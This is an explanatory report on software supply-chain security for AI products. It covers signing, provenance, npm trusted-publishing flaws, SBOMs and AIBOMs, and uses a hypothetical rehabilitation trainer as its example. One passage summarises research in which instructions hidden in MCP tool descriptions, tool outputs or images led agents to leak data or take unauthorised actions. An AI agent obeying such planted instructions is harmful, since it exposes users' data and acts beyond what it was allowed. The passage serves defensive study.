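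Cooldowns, which delay the installation of new releases, work better for popular packages than for obscure ones. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and researchers are likely to look at LiteLLM well before a library with forty users. Attackers can also adapt by writing malware that does nothing for a week, which makes it harder to catch by running it, although scanners can still read the code. If cooldowns become common, their value will depend more on how many people are paid to examine new releases and less on how many users happen to notice a problem.

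Not everyone will wait. The March figures suggest that close to half of LiteLLM's installations got the newest version immediately, in many cases probably because nobody had thought about whether to wait.

### Official advice on AI suppliers

Developers can't use pinning or cooldowns on a supplier whose product they never install, so they have to rely more on asking the supplier questions and on contracts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) advises organisations to identify their suppliers, put security requirements in contracts and agree who is responsible for what.

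The Australian Signals Directorate revised this advice on 5 March 2026, making it considerably more demanding. It now recommends investigating a vendor's security, data handling and suppliers. It also says vendors should report flaws and incidents when they discover them, and buyers should require a list of the components in an AI system. The revision recommends testing each new model version before use and keeping a registry of the versions the organisation has tested and approved, similar to a lock file for models.

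The US National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, is one of seven foreign agencies that co-sealed the guidance. The Australian and American defence agencies are therefore offering buyers the same text on this subject.

The Risk Map from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, matches risks with controls and separates the duties of a model's creator from those of its user. For the grip model, the creator has to protect the training data, because the trainer's developers only see the finished file. The Australian guidance, written for the organisation that buys or builds the system, gives a longer list of things to ask for, but the Risk Map's division of duties is more useful for working out who could act on a request. Many of the coalition's members sell AI products, however, so a buyer should check that the user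 can carry out any duty left to them.

The Australian guidance leaves each organisation to set priorities based on its own risk assessment. It recommends testing new model versions and keeping software patched, but sets no time limit on how long testing may delay an urgent fix. The trainer's developers would have to set that limit themselves.

They could take several contract terms directly from the guidance, which suggests restricting the supplier's use of customer data for training, securing a right to audit, and requiring the supplier to plan for interruptions. It also recommends enforcing signed drivers and firmware for AI hardware, which would be sensible to ask of the glove's manufacturer. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get an audit right from a large cloud provider. It could still ask for prompt notice of a breach, and choose a smaller supplier if the large one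 refuses.

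## Signatures and provenance

After choosing a component and a version, the trainer's developers still have to check that they received the right file. A hash lets them compare it with a known copy, and a signature lets them check who approved it. A provenance record shows what source the file came from and how a build system made it.

### What each check proves

Suppose the glove's maker offers a driver on its website and prints the driver's SHA-256 hash beside the link. The developers compute the hash of their download and compare it with the printed one. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results, or about 10^77, so an attacker has no realistic way to find a different file with the same hash. But an attacker who can replace the driver on the website can probably replace the printed hash too. A match therefore shows that the download is the file the printed hash was computed from, but not who made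 that file.

The driver's maker has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Software uses the private key and the driver's hash to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. An attacker who breaks into the website but doesn't get the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered driver.

Developers checking a signature have to get the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. After the March attack, LiteLLM published a command for checking its container images. The command fetched the public key from the project's GitHub repository, under the same release tag as the image. An attacker who could change both the repository and the image could have replaced the key with one that matched a malicious image.

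A provenance record describes how a file was built and is usually signed by the build platform. It identifies the finished file by its hash and lists the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build instructions. A valid signature proves that the record came from the platform, but the record's accuracy depends on how well the platform resists tampering. Even an accurate record doesn't show that the source code was safe.

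### Keyless signing with Sigstore

A publisher who signs with a permanent key has to protect it for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids this by using a key that exists only briefly. When a pipeline on GitHub signs a release with Sigstore, the process works like this:

1. The pipeline creates a new pair of keys.
2. GitHub gives the pipeline an identity token, which names the repository, the branch and the workflow, the file of build instructions that is running.
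3. The pipeline proves its identity with the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity and expires after ten minutes.
4. The pipeline signs the release's hash and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature. Operators can add entries to the log but can't change old ones without leaving evidence.

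The user's software checks that the signature matches the file, that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the log contains the entry. The certificate has usually expired by then, so the software also needs proof, from the log or a separate timestamping service, that the file was signed within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime.

Rekor arranges its log entries in a tree of hashes, so users can check that an entry is in the log without downloading all of it. The proof needs only about log₂(*n*) hashes for *n* entries, or about 30 for a billion entries. Publishers can also find signatures made in their name that they don't recognise, but only if somebody searches the log for them.

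Finally, the user has to compare the identity in the certificate with the one they expected, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature. The owner of the lookalike "Berri-AI" could get a genuine certificate for that name, and a user who checked only for a valid signature would accept the lookalike's.

Keyless signing also means publishers don't have to distribute replacement keys. LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key on 23 October and, a week later, added the new key's fingerprint to its incident notice so that users could recognise it. LiteLLM's keyless signatures, which began with version 1.111.0-dev.3, don't require a published fingerprint.

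### SLSA's build levels

SLSA, the framework whose glossary defines artifacts, ranks builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance.

| Build level | What it demands | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record for each release, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Someone altering the file or its record after the build |
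| 3 | A platform that stops builds from influencing each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build, including by another run in the same project |

The levels describe only how a package was built, so a publisher could build malware at level 3. Level 3 does forbid one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, the method attackers used to get into the Ultralytics and TanStack releases. TanStack's malicious packages still had valid provenance because its real pipeline had built them. The sample workflow in npm's documentation now turns caching off, with a note never to use caching in release builds.

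### Trusted publishing

A registry can use the same kind of identity token to decide who may upload a package. With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The pipeline no longer has to store a permanent key like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March.

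GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced the feature in July 2025, with provenance records by default. But npm creates these records only for public packages built from public repositories on GitHub or GitLab, so a package published from CircleCI can use trusted publishing and still have no provenance record.

Turning on trusted publishing doesn't disable older tokens, so npm recommends that maintainers block them separately. Ultralytics had not done the equivalent on PyPI. The attack on TanStack relied on a stolen short-lived credential, which contradicts the npm documentation's claim that its short-lived tokens cannot be extracted or reused.

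### The npm flaw that exposed 1,500 packages

On 6 June 2026 Bloom Security told GitHub, which owns npm, that an attacker could take over some packages without stealing a credential. A maintainer might authorise a repository to publish a package, then rename, move or delete the repository. The attacker could then register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and receive permission to publish the package.

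GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm checked the repository's name instead. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, compared this to a lock that would open for anyone who moved into a house after its owner left. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026), Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. The resulting release had a valid provenance record that named the attacker's repository.

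Accounts differ on which packages were at risk. Zorz reports that npm did not check the permanent numbers. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that npm ignored them only until the first successful release from the repository. The narrower account is more convincing because it quotes Myers saying this. It means the exposed packages were mostly those whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing, never used it, and then abandoned the repository name.

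Bloom counted more than 1,500 such packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages roughly 670 each, so most were probably obscure, but a popular package can still depend on an obscure one indirectly. Adebayo reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the counted packages. This shows that the packages were in use, but not that anyone had hijacked them. Myers said it was unknown whether attackers had exploited the flaw.

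GitHub confirmed the report within three days but took 118 days to announce a fix. Since 2 October, a new trusted-publishing configuration expires unless the project publishes with it within 48 hours, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. An attacker can therefore no longer use one that a project has left unused for months. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had also tied older configurations to permanent identities. If The Hacker News is right, older configurations that projects had already used to publish were safe anyway.

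GitHub already knew about this weakness. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced permanent numbers in the part of its tokens that cloud services use to recognise a repository. Without these numbers, someone who took over a recycled name could get into the previous owner's cloud account. Abandoned account names on Hugging Face created the same problem for models.

### Signing models and firmware

A large model can consist of dozens of files. The publisher can hash each file, record the filenames and hashes in a list called a manifest, and sign the manifest instead of every file. A user checks the manifest's signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those listed.

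A processor core that hashes 1 GB a second would take 140 seconds to hash a model with 140 GB of weights in 30 files. Ten cores could hash different files at the same time and finish in about 14 seconds if the disk kept up. If the publisher later corrects a small settings file, it needs to hash only that file again before signing a new manifest.

The filenames in the manifest stop an attacker from swapping two files. The user's software should also reject any file that isn't listed, because an attacker could otherwise add a Python script or pickle file without changing any signed file. For the same reason, the manifest has to cover the settings, scripts and chat template along with the weights, even if the weights are in safetensors format. The signature will still be valid if the publisher signs a model that contains a backdoor.

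Firmware can be signed too, but the device itself checks the signature. A haptic glove's start-up code can hold the maker's public key and reject any update without a matching signature. It should also reject versions older than the installed one, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Neither check would stop an attack like the one on SolarWinds, where intruders planted a backdoor before the company signed the product.

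### How many publishers sign

The best available count of trusted publishing on npm covers only the 27 most-downloaded packages. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*, written some time after March 2026, found that about half of them did not use it. Commit sells package scores. It detects trusted publishing by looking for provenance, so it could have missed packages published from CircleCI. Availability is no longer the main obstacle, since GitHub announced in April 2026 that trusted publishing covered the build services used by a large majority of npm publishers (*npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI*).

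Model signing is recent. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its catalogue. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool the following month. Hugging Face lets publishers sign the changes they upload but does not require it.

Device makers usually distribute firmware through their own updaters, so it is hard for outsiders to count how much of it is signed. Windows has stricter rules for drivers. Since 2016, new installations of Windows 10 have generally refused to load new kernel drivers that Microsoft has not signed. That rule could cover a haptic glove's driver, but not the firmware inside the glove.

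### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Signatures are good at detecting changes made to a file after its release. Wiz warned that an attacker could break into a store of container images and plant settings that exploit the NVIDIA toolkit flaw. The altered image would then no longer match its publisher's signature. Signatures offer little protection when the attacker controls the signing process, as in LiteLLM's October release.

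On 1 June 2026, attackers published versions of more than 30 Red Hat npm packages containing a worm that stole credentials. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that the attackers used a maintainer's hijacked account to put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but npm accepted a workflow with the right filename from any branch. The packages' provenance was valid and correctly recorded the temporary branch, but Proulx points out that nobody checked the branch.

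In August, an attacker got ten malicious versions of a project with 671,000 downloads a month onto npm without hijacking an account. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), the project's release workflow ran whenever anyone commented "npm publish" on a proposed change, so the attacker only had to propose malicious code and post the comment. In October, GitHub updated npm to reject publishing tokens from comment-triggered workflows. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

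| Malicious release in 2026 | What was genuine | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| mistralai 2.4.6, May | The package name | Rejecting releases without the usual provenance |
| TanStack, May | The repository, workflow and provenance | Rebuilding the package without the poisoned cache |
| Red Hat, June | The repository, workflow filename and provenance | Checking the branch |
| openapi-react-query-codegen, August | The repository and workflow | A maintainer's approval before publication |
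| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October | The release pipeline and signature | Rebuilding from the real source; approval outside GitHub |

### Rebuilding a release

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source and tools gets exactly the same file. Many builds aren't, because the tools insert the date, a folder name or a list of files in varying order. Once a project has removed these differences, outsiders can rebuild each release and treat a different hash as a sign of tampering.

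Rebuilding LiteLLM from "BerriAI/litellm" in October would have produced a different file from the one on PyPI. But anyone who followed the pipeline's altered instructions would have fetched the lookalike source and reproduced the malware exactly, so rebuilders need to decide independently which source is correct. The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a comparison that took longer would have protected only people who had waited to install it.

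Outsiders can check some of the steps after a model's training this way, but not the training itself. If a publisher converts the grip model from pickle to another format without changing the numbers, anyone with the original can confirm in an isolated environment that the weights match.

### Approval outside the pipeline

npm's staged publishing lets a workflow submit a release but not make it public. A maintainer has to approve the release with a second login factor, and the pipeline's own token can't be used to approve it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer can approve the release only after npm has scanned it for malware.

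The approval takes place on npm, so someone who controls a project's GitHub organisation can't switch it off from GitHub. LiteLLM's approvals were on GitHub, where the attacker had an owner's token. npm's feature would not have covered LiteLLM's main package, which is published on PyPI, but a similar arrangement there would have forced the attacker to compromise a second service. It would still have worked only if a maintainer examined the release instead of approving it out of habit.

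GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that extend the method to projects that can't yet use trusted publishing. A thief with one of these tokens can't publish a new version directly but can still change which existing version a tag points to. npm plans to end direct publishing with tokens that bypass the second login factor in January 2027.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, goes further and says the most secure option for many projects is for a maintainer to publish by hand from their own computer. Publishing this way avoids the pipeline attacks in the table and suits a critical library with a few careful maintainers. But users get no provenance from a build platform, and the axios attack showed that a capable group can deceive a trusted maintainer.

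### What users can check

Publishers can close some gaps themselves. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends that maintainers fill in npm's GitHub environment field, which many configurations leave blank. A project can restrict the named environment to protected branches. Users can't see whether a maintainer has done this, but they can write rules for the provenance they receive.

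For an important package, the trainer's developers could require a provenance record with the expected repository number, workflow and release branch. Checking the repository number would reveal that someone had taken over an abandoned name, and checking the branch would have caught the Red Hat releases. The developers have to enforce these rules in their own build, because a standard check confirms that a record is valid but doesn't compare its branch with the one they expected.

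The same rules could have missed LiteLLM's October release. A provenance record normally identifies the repository whose workflow ran, and LiteLLM's release repository was genuine. The record would show the lookalike source only if the build platform also recorded what the workflow downloaded, and the developers would then need a rule comparing that source with the real one.

They also can't demand provenance from all 300 packages while many popular ones have none. They could start by requiring it for packages that handle credentials or patients' data, and investigate whenever a package that used to have provenance arrives without it. Some of these investigations will turn out to be false alarms, such as when a project moves its builds to CircleCI, but the rule would have stopped mistralai 2.4.6.

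## Bills of materials for software and AI

The rehabilitation trainer's developers could check every signature and still install a release that later turns out to be malicious. They would then have to find every copy quickly. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components, lets them search for the release without examining each product again.

### What an SBOM records

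CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with 17 partner agencies, sets out 17 fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components. The other nine describe the list itself, including who made it, when, with which tool and at what stage of the build. According to FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements*, the 2021 version had only seven fields and did not include a hash. Without a hash, a genuine file and a tampered copy with the same name and version look identical in the list.

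Here is a short SBOM for the trainer, assuming it uses LiteLLM as a library to send its inference requests. All values except LiteLLM's details are invented.

| Component | Version | Producer | Identifier or hash | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a Python library | 1.83.7 | BerriAI | pkg:pypi/litellm@1.83.7; SHA-256 5784a1d9… | Part of the trainer |
| Grip model | Revision 7c41e0 | A university laboratory | SHA-256 b20f93… | Part of the trainer |
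| Grip recordings, a dataset | 2.0 | The same laboratory | Hash unknown | Training data for the grip model |
| Glove firmware | 4.1.2 | The glove's maker | SHA-256 e8d517… | Runs on the glove |
| Inference service | Unknown | The inference company | Address withheld | Receives measurements and returns settings |

LiteLLM's first identifier is a package URL, which combines the registry, name and version in a form that software can search for. The developers don't know the hash of the recordings because the laboratory never gave them the files. They know the inference service's address but have left it out of the copy they give to clinics. CISA asks authors to distinguish unknown from withheld information, so a clinic knows which gaps it could ask the developers to fill.

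The 2021 elements covered only top-level dependencies, which for the trainer are the 20 libraries its developers chose. The 2026 version also covers transitive dependencies, so the full list should include all 300 packages.

### The trainer in SPDX and CycloneDX

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation supports, began as a way to track open-source licences. CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, focuses on security. Both can now describe AI components.

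| Component | In CycloneDX | In SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Python library | A component of type "library" | A package whose purpose is "library" |
| Model | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with an optional model card | An AI package, with fields for training, limitations and other details |
| Dataset | A component of type "data" | A dataset package, with fields for origin, collection and sensitivity |
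| Firmware | A component of type "firmware" | A package whose purpose is "firmware" |
| Cloud service | An entry in a separate list of services, which can show what data goes in and out | No type of its own, so the author has to describe it in another way |

CycloneDX and SPDX can both link the grip model to the recordings. In CycloneDX, the model card refers to the dataset's entry, while SPDX has a relationship called "trainedOn". If the developers converted their list from CycloneDX to SPDX 3.0, they could lose the structured record of which measurements go to the inference company.

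Older comparisons of the formats can be out of date. *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) reported that only CycloneDX could record whether a vulnerability affects a product, but SPDX 3.0 has since added this.

### Finding every copy of a malicious release

Suppose a company maintains 40 products, including the trainer, and learns that LiteLLM 1.107.0 is malicious. If it has kept an SBOM for every build, it can search in this order:

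1. **Products.** The team searches all its SBOMs for the package URL and the malicious file's hash. It finds the release in the trainer and in an appointment system.
2. **Builds.** Each SBOM belongs to one build, so the matches identify two builds of the trainer and one of the appointment system.
3. **Hosts.** The company's deployment records show that those builds went to 25 clinic laptops and 6 servers. The SBOMs don't contain this information.
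4. **Credentials.** The team isolates the 31 machines and replaces every credential that the malware could have reached on them or in the build pipeline.

A search of stored SBOMs could take minutes. Without SBOMs, someone would have to examine each product. At half an hour each, 40 products would take 20 hours of work, or four hours for a team of five. In October, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials less than three hours after PyPI quarantined the release, so a team of five that started at the quarantine would still have been searching.

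The company has to keep the SBOMs of old releases too, because a clinic may still be using one.

### Packages that leave no trace in the release

Suppose the trainer's pipeline installed the newest LiteLLM, version 1.107.0, at noon on 21 October to run a test, then deleted it before packaging the trainer. The malware could have stolen the pipeline's credentials during the test. But the finished trainer doesn't contain that version, so its SBOM correctly omits it and the search finds nothing.

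CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. That definition excludes many tools used only during the build. Trivy, the compromised scanner behind the March attack, was one such tool, so a complete SBOM for LiteLLM could have omitted it.

CISA also says that if an SBOM doesn't list a vulnerable component, the recipient should be able to conclude that the vulnerability doesn't affect them. That conclusion is reasonable for a flaw in the finished product if the list is complete, but it is unsafe for a malicious package, which could have stolen a key or altered another file before the build deleted the package.

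The stage at which a tool makes the list affects what it finds.

| When the tool makes the list | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the build | Source code and lock files | Packages that a build step installs without using the lock file |
| During the build | The packages that go into the product | Tools that run in another step; code that the program downloads later |
| After the build | The finished file | Anything the build deleted; libraries compiled into a larger file without their names |

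The 2026 elements include a field for this stage, so a recipient can see why two lists for the same release differ.

To find short-lived packages, the company needs a separate record of what its pipeline installed. CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0 have optional sections for build steps and tools. Logs from a private package mirror would also help because they show which machines requested LiteLLM 1.107.0, including developers' laptops that never contributed to a release. A machine that installed the package from its own cache might not appear in those logs.

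### When a listed flaw does no harm

Scanning an SBOM can also flag flaws that don't affect the product. Suppose an older release of the trainer contains a version of LiteLLM with the database flaw that attackers tried to exploit in April. A clinic's scanner would find that version in the SBOM and report the trainer as vulnerable, even though the flaw is in LiteLLM's proxy server, which the trainer never starts.

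The developers can explain this in a vulnerability-exploitability (VEX) statement, which gives a product's status for a particular vulnerability, usually "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". The developers would choose "not affected" and state that the trainer never runs the vulnerable code. The clinic's software can then remove the alarm automatically.

The clinic has to trust the developers' judgement, and the statement can become wrong. If a later version of the trainer starts the proxy, the developers need to issue a new statement, and a clinic that still applied the old one would hide a real problem.

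The same reasoning doesn't work for malware such as LiteLLM 1.107.0, which didn't need the proxy in order to run.

### How accurate and common SBOMs are

Stalnaker and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Balliu and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on Java software and compared the results with the dependencies that Maven, a Java build tool, identified. The tools found different sets of dependencies and missed much of Maven's list.

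Two lists of the same length can differ considerably. If each of two tools finds 240 of the trainer's 300 packages, both could have found the same 240, or they could have only 180 in common, with another 120 packages each appearing in just one list. If one of the 300 packages, chosen at random, were malicious, a company that used only one tool would have a one in five chance of missing it.

CISA says that SBOM tools have advanced far beyond those of 2021. Current tools may therefore be more accurate, but CISA gives no error rates. It suggests checking an SBOM against source repositories or an analysis of the finished program. A signature on the SBOM would not show whether the list is complete.

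The evidence on adoption is also dated and seems contradictory. In a Linux Foundation survey of 400 organisations, an estimated 78% expected to use SBOMs by 2022 and 88% by 2023. But Tang and colleagues found recognisable SBOMs in fewer than ten of the more than 24,000 GitHub repositories of C and C++ software they examined. Stalnaker and colleagues cite both results. The survey measured organisations' plans, while the repository search would have missed SBOMs that companies made during a build and kept private. Neither study shows how many organisations could use their SBOMs in an emergency.

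Stalnaker and colleagues surveyed 138 practitioners and interviewed eight of them. They identified 12 main challenges, including poor tools and the difficulty of keeping software bills of materials up to date and verifying them.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA said in 2023 that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should include AI models and the data they depend on. The 2026 minimum elements for SBOMs apply to AI systems but add no AI-specific fields.

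Those fields come from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) guidance of 12 May. It divides the information in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) into seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. For the grip model, the developers would record who produced it, which earlier models it came from and how the laboratory trained it. For the recordings, they would state where the data came from and whether it includes medical information. They would also describe how measurements flow to the inference company.

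If developers had completed such records for every image generator, researchers could have searched the records for models trained on LAION-5B, the dataset in which investigators found child abuse images. But the guidance is voluntary, and a publisher can fill in several of the fields with a link to a document, which is harder to search automatically.

The hash field may also leave out some files, because the guidance describes it as a hash of the weights, the model file or other related artifacts, and a publisher could hash only the weights. The trainer's developers should instead list every file in the model's repository with its own hash, as in a signed manifest.

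Even a complete list may not show that two components are no longer compatible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an adapter depends on a particular base model, and a search index on the model that created it, but no package manager enforces these dependencies. Similarly, new glove firmware might report finger positions on a different scale from the one in the grip model's training data. The AIBOM would still list the firmware and model versions correctly, but the model would misjudge every patient.

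### Tests of an automated AIBOM

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to create and check AIBOMs automatically. They designed it for trusted research environments, which are secure systems for analysing sensitive data such as health records. The system lists the installed packages before an analysis starts, tracks what the analysis loads, and hashes the model and the results. It also looks up each component in public vulnerability databases.

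| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking 25 AIBOM files for errors in structure or content | It detected all the faulty files |
| Rebuilding the software in four separate environments | 98.7% fidelity to the original |
| Matching components to known vulnerabilities in 17 workflows | 96.2% of its matches were correct, and it found 91.4% of the matches it should have found |
| Staff time for each check | Fell from 110 to 41 minutes |

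The system identified 181 different vulnerabilities among the 6,520 components in the 17 workflows. It missed about one match in twelve, mainly because older containers had undocumented dependencies and unclear version numbers. The imperfect rebuilds had a similar cause. Some operating-system libraries were added during the analysis, so the original list did not include them. Automation saved time but did not solve this problem of short-lived components.

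Radanliev and colleagues ran these tests under controlled conditions, partly by replaying earlier analyses. The vulnerability test covered flaws already in public databases, so it doesn't show how quickly a company would find a newly discovered malicious release. The system also couldn't tell whether a publisher had described its training data truthfully.

The example file also labels its model "ai-model" instead of "machine-learning-model", the term CycloneDX uses, so other CycloneDX tools might reject the file or overlook the model.

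### Listing what an agent's tools can do

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including a field for how much an AI system can decide on its own, which would help estimate the damage from a compromise, but left it out. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes something more detailed for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to find and use outside tools.

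Suppose the trainer's developers add an agent that emails each therapist a weekly summary. An ordinary SBOM would list the email tool's name and version. Hao and Tan's list, the Semantic MCP-BOM, would also record the tool description the agent reads, whether the tool can send messages to any address, whether its server checks the address, and whether it keeps a log. Developers who compared the lists from before and after an update could notice a new instruction in the description even if the tool's name had not changed.

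Hao and Tan tested attacks on agents that handled email, documents and cryptocurrency. The attackers hid instructions in tool descriptions, in the output of malicious tools or in images. Of 2,579 completed runs with four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, 31.9% ended in a data leak or an unauthorised action. Current models may behave differently.

To see whether the list could reveal weaknesses in advance, the researchers used it to check for four common mistakes, such as failing to restrict where a tool can send data. They tested 24 cases, half of which contained a mistake. The check flagged all 12 cases with a mistake, but also 9 of the 12 sound ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of mistakes found, was 0.73. Flagging every case would have scored 0.67, only slightly less. Checking lists that had only component names found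 nothing, but that was largely by design, because the checks needed information that those lists don't contain.

The researchers also calculated a risk score for each server:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a weighted count of the sensitive things a server can do, and control coverage is the share of them that has safeguards. The document server started with an exposure of 18 and a coverage of 0.125, so its residual risk was 18 × (1 − 0.125) = 15.75. Extra safeguards raised the coverage to 0.7 and cut the risk to 5.4, but in a test with 36 runs, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 8.3% to 25%. The test was small, and attacks on the other two servers became less successful, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the score alone.

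A list also can't reveal that an agent copied a patient's report from one tool to another. Hao and Tan needed a log of the agent's actions to show that.

### Current rules in the United States and the EU

CISA's minimum elements and the G7 guidance create no legal duties. US federal agencies also gained more freedom on 23 January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, withdrew two earlier policies. Agencies no longer have to collect formal statements from suppliers about secure development (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026), but they must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware.

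An agency can include a right to an SBOM in a contract. Vought says that a contract for a cloud platform should ask for a list of what is running in production. Some programmes expect more. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) says that contractors interested in Golden Dome, the US missile-defence programme, will need detailed bills of materials covering the whole supply chain.

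The rules for connected medical devices are stricter. Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software when a manufacturer submits a "cyber device" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies*. Elavorn's *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance Feb 2026* describes a cyber device as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The trainer would probably qualify if its developers had to submit it for review.

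FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's current guidance, adds recommendations to this legal duty. Blue Goat Cyber's *All regulatory tracker entries* says that the SBOM needs to list component names, versions and suppliers, while VEX statements are optional. The trainer's developers should therefore get the details of the glove's software before committing to buy the glove. An entry marked "unknown" could cause trouble in the review even if the developers honestly don't have the information.

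The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require SBOMs for a much wider range of connected products from 11 December 2027. They must be machine-readable and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to the text quoted in *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, a guide to the Act. A manufacturer whose product contains 300 libraries could therefore comply by listing only 20, if the other 280 are dependencies of those 20. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, though the European Commission may do so later.

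Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours since 11 September 2026, fifteen months before the SBOM requirement takes effect. A manufacturer without an SBOM may struggle to work out in time which of its products contain a component under attack.

The Act excludes products that the EU's medical-device regulation covers. It would therefore apply to a haptic glove sold for games, but not to the trainer if the developers sold it as a medical device.

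### Do SBOMs help defenders or attackers more?

An SBOM would not have stopped anyone from installing LiteLLM 1.107.0. Vought calls the withdrawn federal policy, whose tools included SBOMs, "unproven and burdensome".

The main argument for SBOMs is that they shorten the response to an attack. CISA says they significantly improve response times but gives no measurements, and Radanliev and colleagues saved time on routine checks rather than on responding to an attack. The argument is still convincing for an organisation with many products, because searching one collection of lists is faster than examining each product. The time saved depends on the lists being reasonably complete and on the organisation knowing where each build is installed. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also warns that an AIBOM is not enough by itself and has to be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

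An SBOM would help the trainer's developers less than it would help their customers. The developers have only one product and can already search its lock file for a Python package, although an SBOM would also list the model, firmware and cloud service. A hospital that uses 200 products from different suppliers can't see their lock files. Without SBOMs, it would have to ask every supplier about LiteLLM and wait for answers.

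Critics also worry that an SBOM could show attackers which outdated components a product contains. The risk is small for the trainer's Python packages, because anyone with a copy of the program can probably identify most of them. It is greater for the glove's closed firmware, where a list could save an attacker weeks of analysis. But keeping the list secret would leave any outdated components in place, and clinics would not know to ask for an update.

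Suppliers can share an SBOM with customers without publishing it. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish their SBOMs, and CISA accepts access controls as long as authorised users can still load the data into their security tools. The trainer's developers could give each clinic the SBOM under a confidentiality agreement. With dozens of clinics holding copies, the developers should expect one to leak eventually, so they should update any component whose version number they would be afraid to reveal.

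## Application security and limiting the damage

With an SBOM, the rehabilitation trainer's developers can find a malicious package quickly, but the package's code may already have been running for hours. What it could steal depends on decisions they made long before, such as which keys they kept on the same machine. It makes sense to assume that one of the 300 packages will turn malicious and to decide in advance what it could reach.

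### The steps of a credential theft

A typical credential theft has five steps. Future AGI's breakdown of the March LiteLLM malware illustrates several of them.

1. The victim's machine runs the malicious code.
2. The code searches for credentials. The March malware looked through command histories, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets as well as the usual key files.
3. The code sends what it found to the attacker. The March malware encrypted the data and sent it to a lookalike of LiteLLM's own web domain.
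4. The attacker uses the credentials to enter other systems.
5. The attacker keeps a way back in. The March malware installed a background service that kept asking a server for more programs to run, and placed highly privileged containers on every cluster machine it could reach.

Pinning and signature checks aim to prevent the first step. If they fail, the developers can still interrupt the other four.

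### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. The trainer's chart library has far more access than it needs because it shares all the trainer's permissions. The developers could move chart drawing into a separate program that runs under its own account and receives only the numbers for one chart. Malicious code in the library would then find no keys or recordings.

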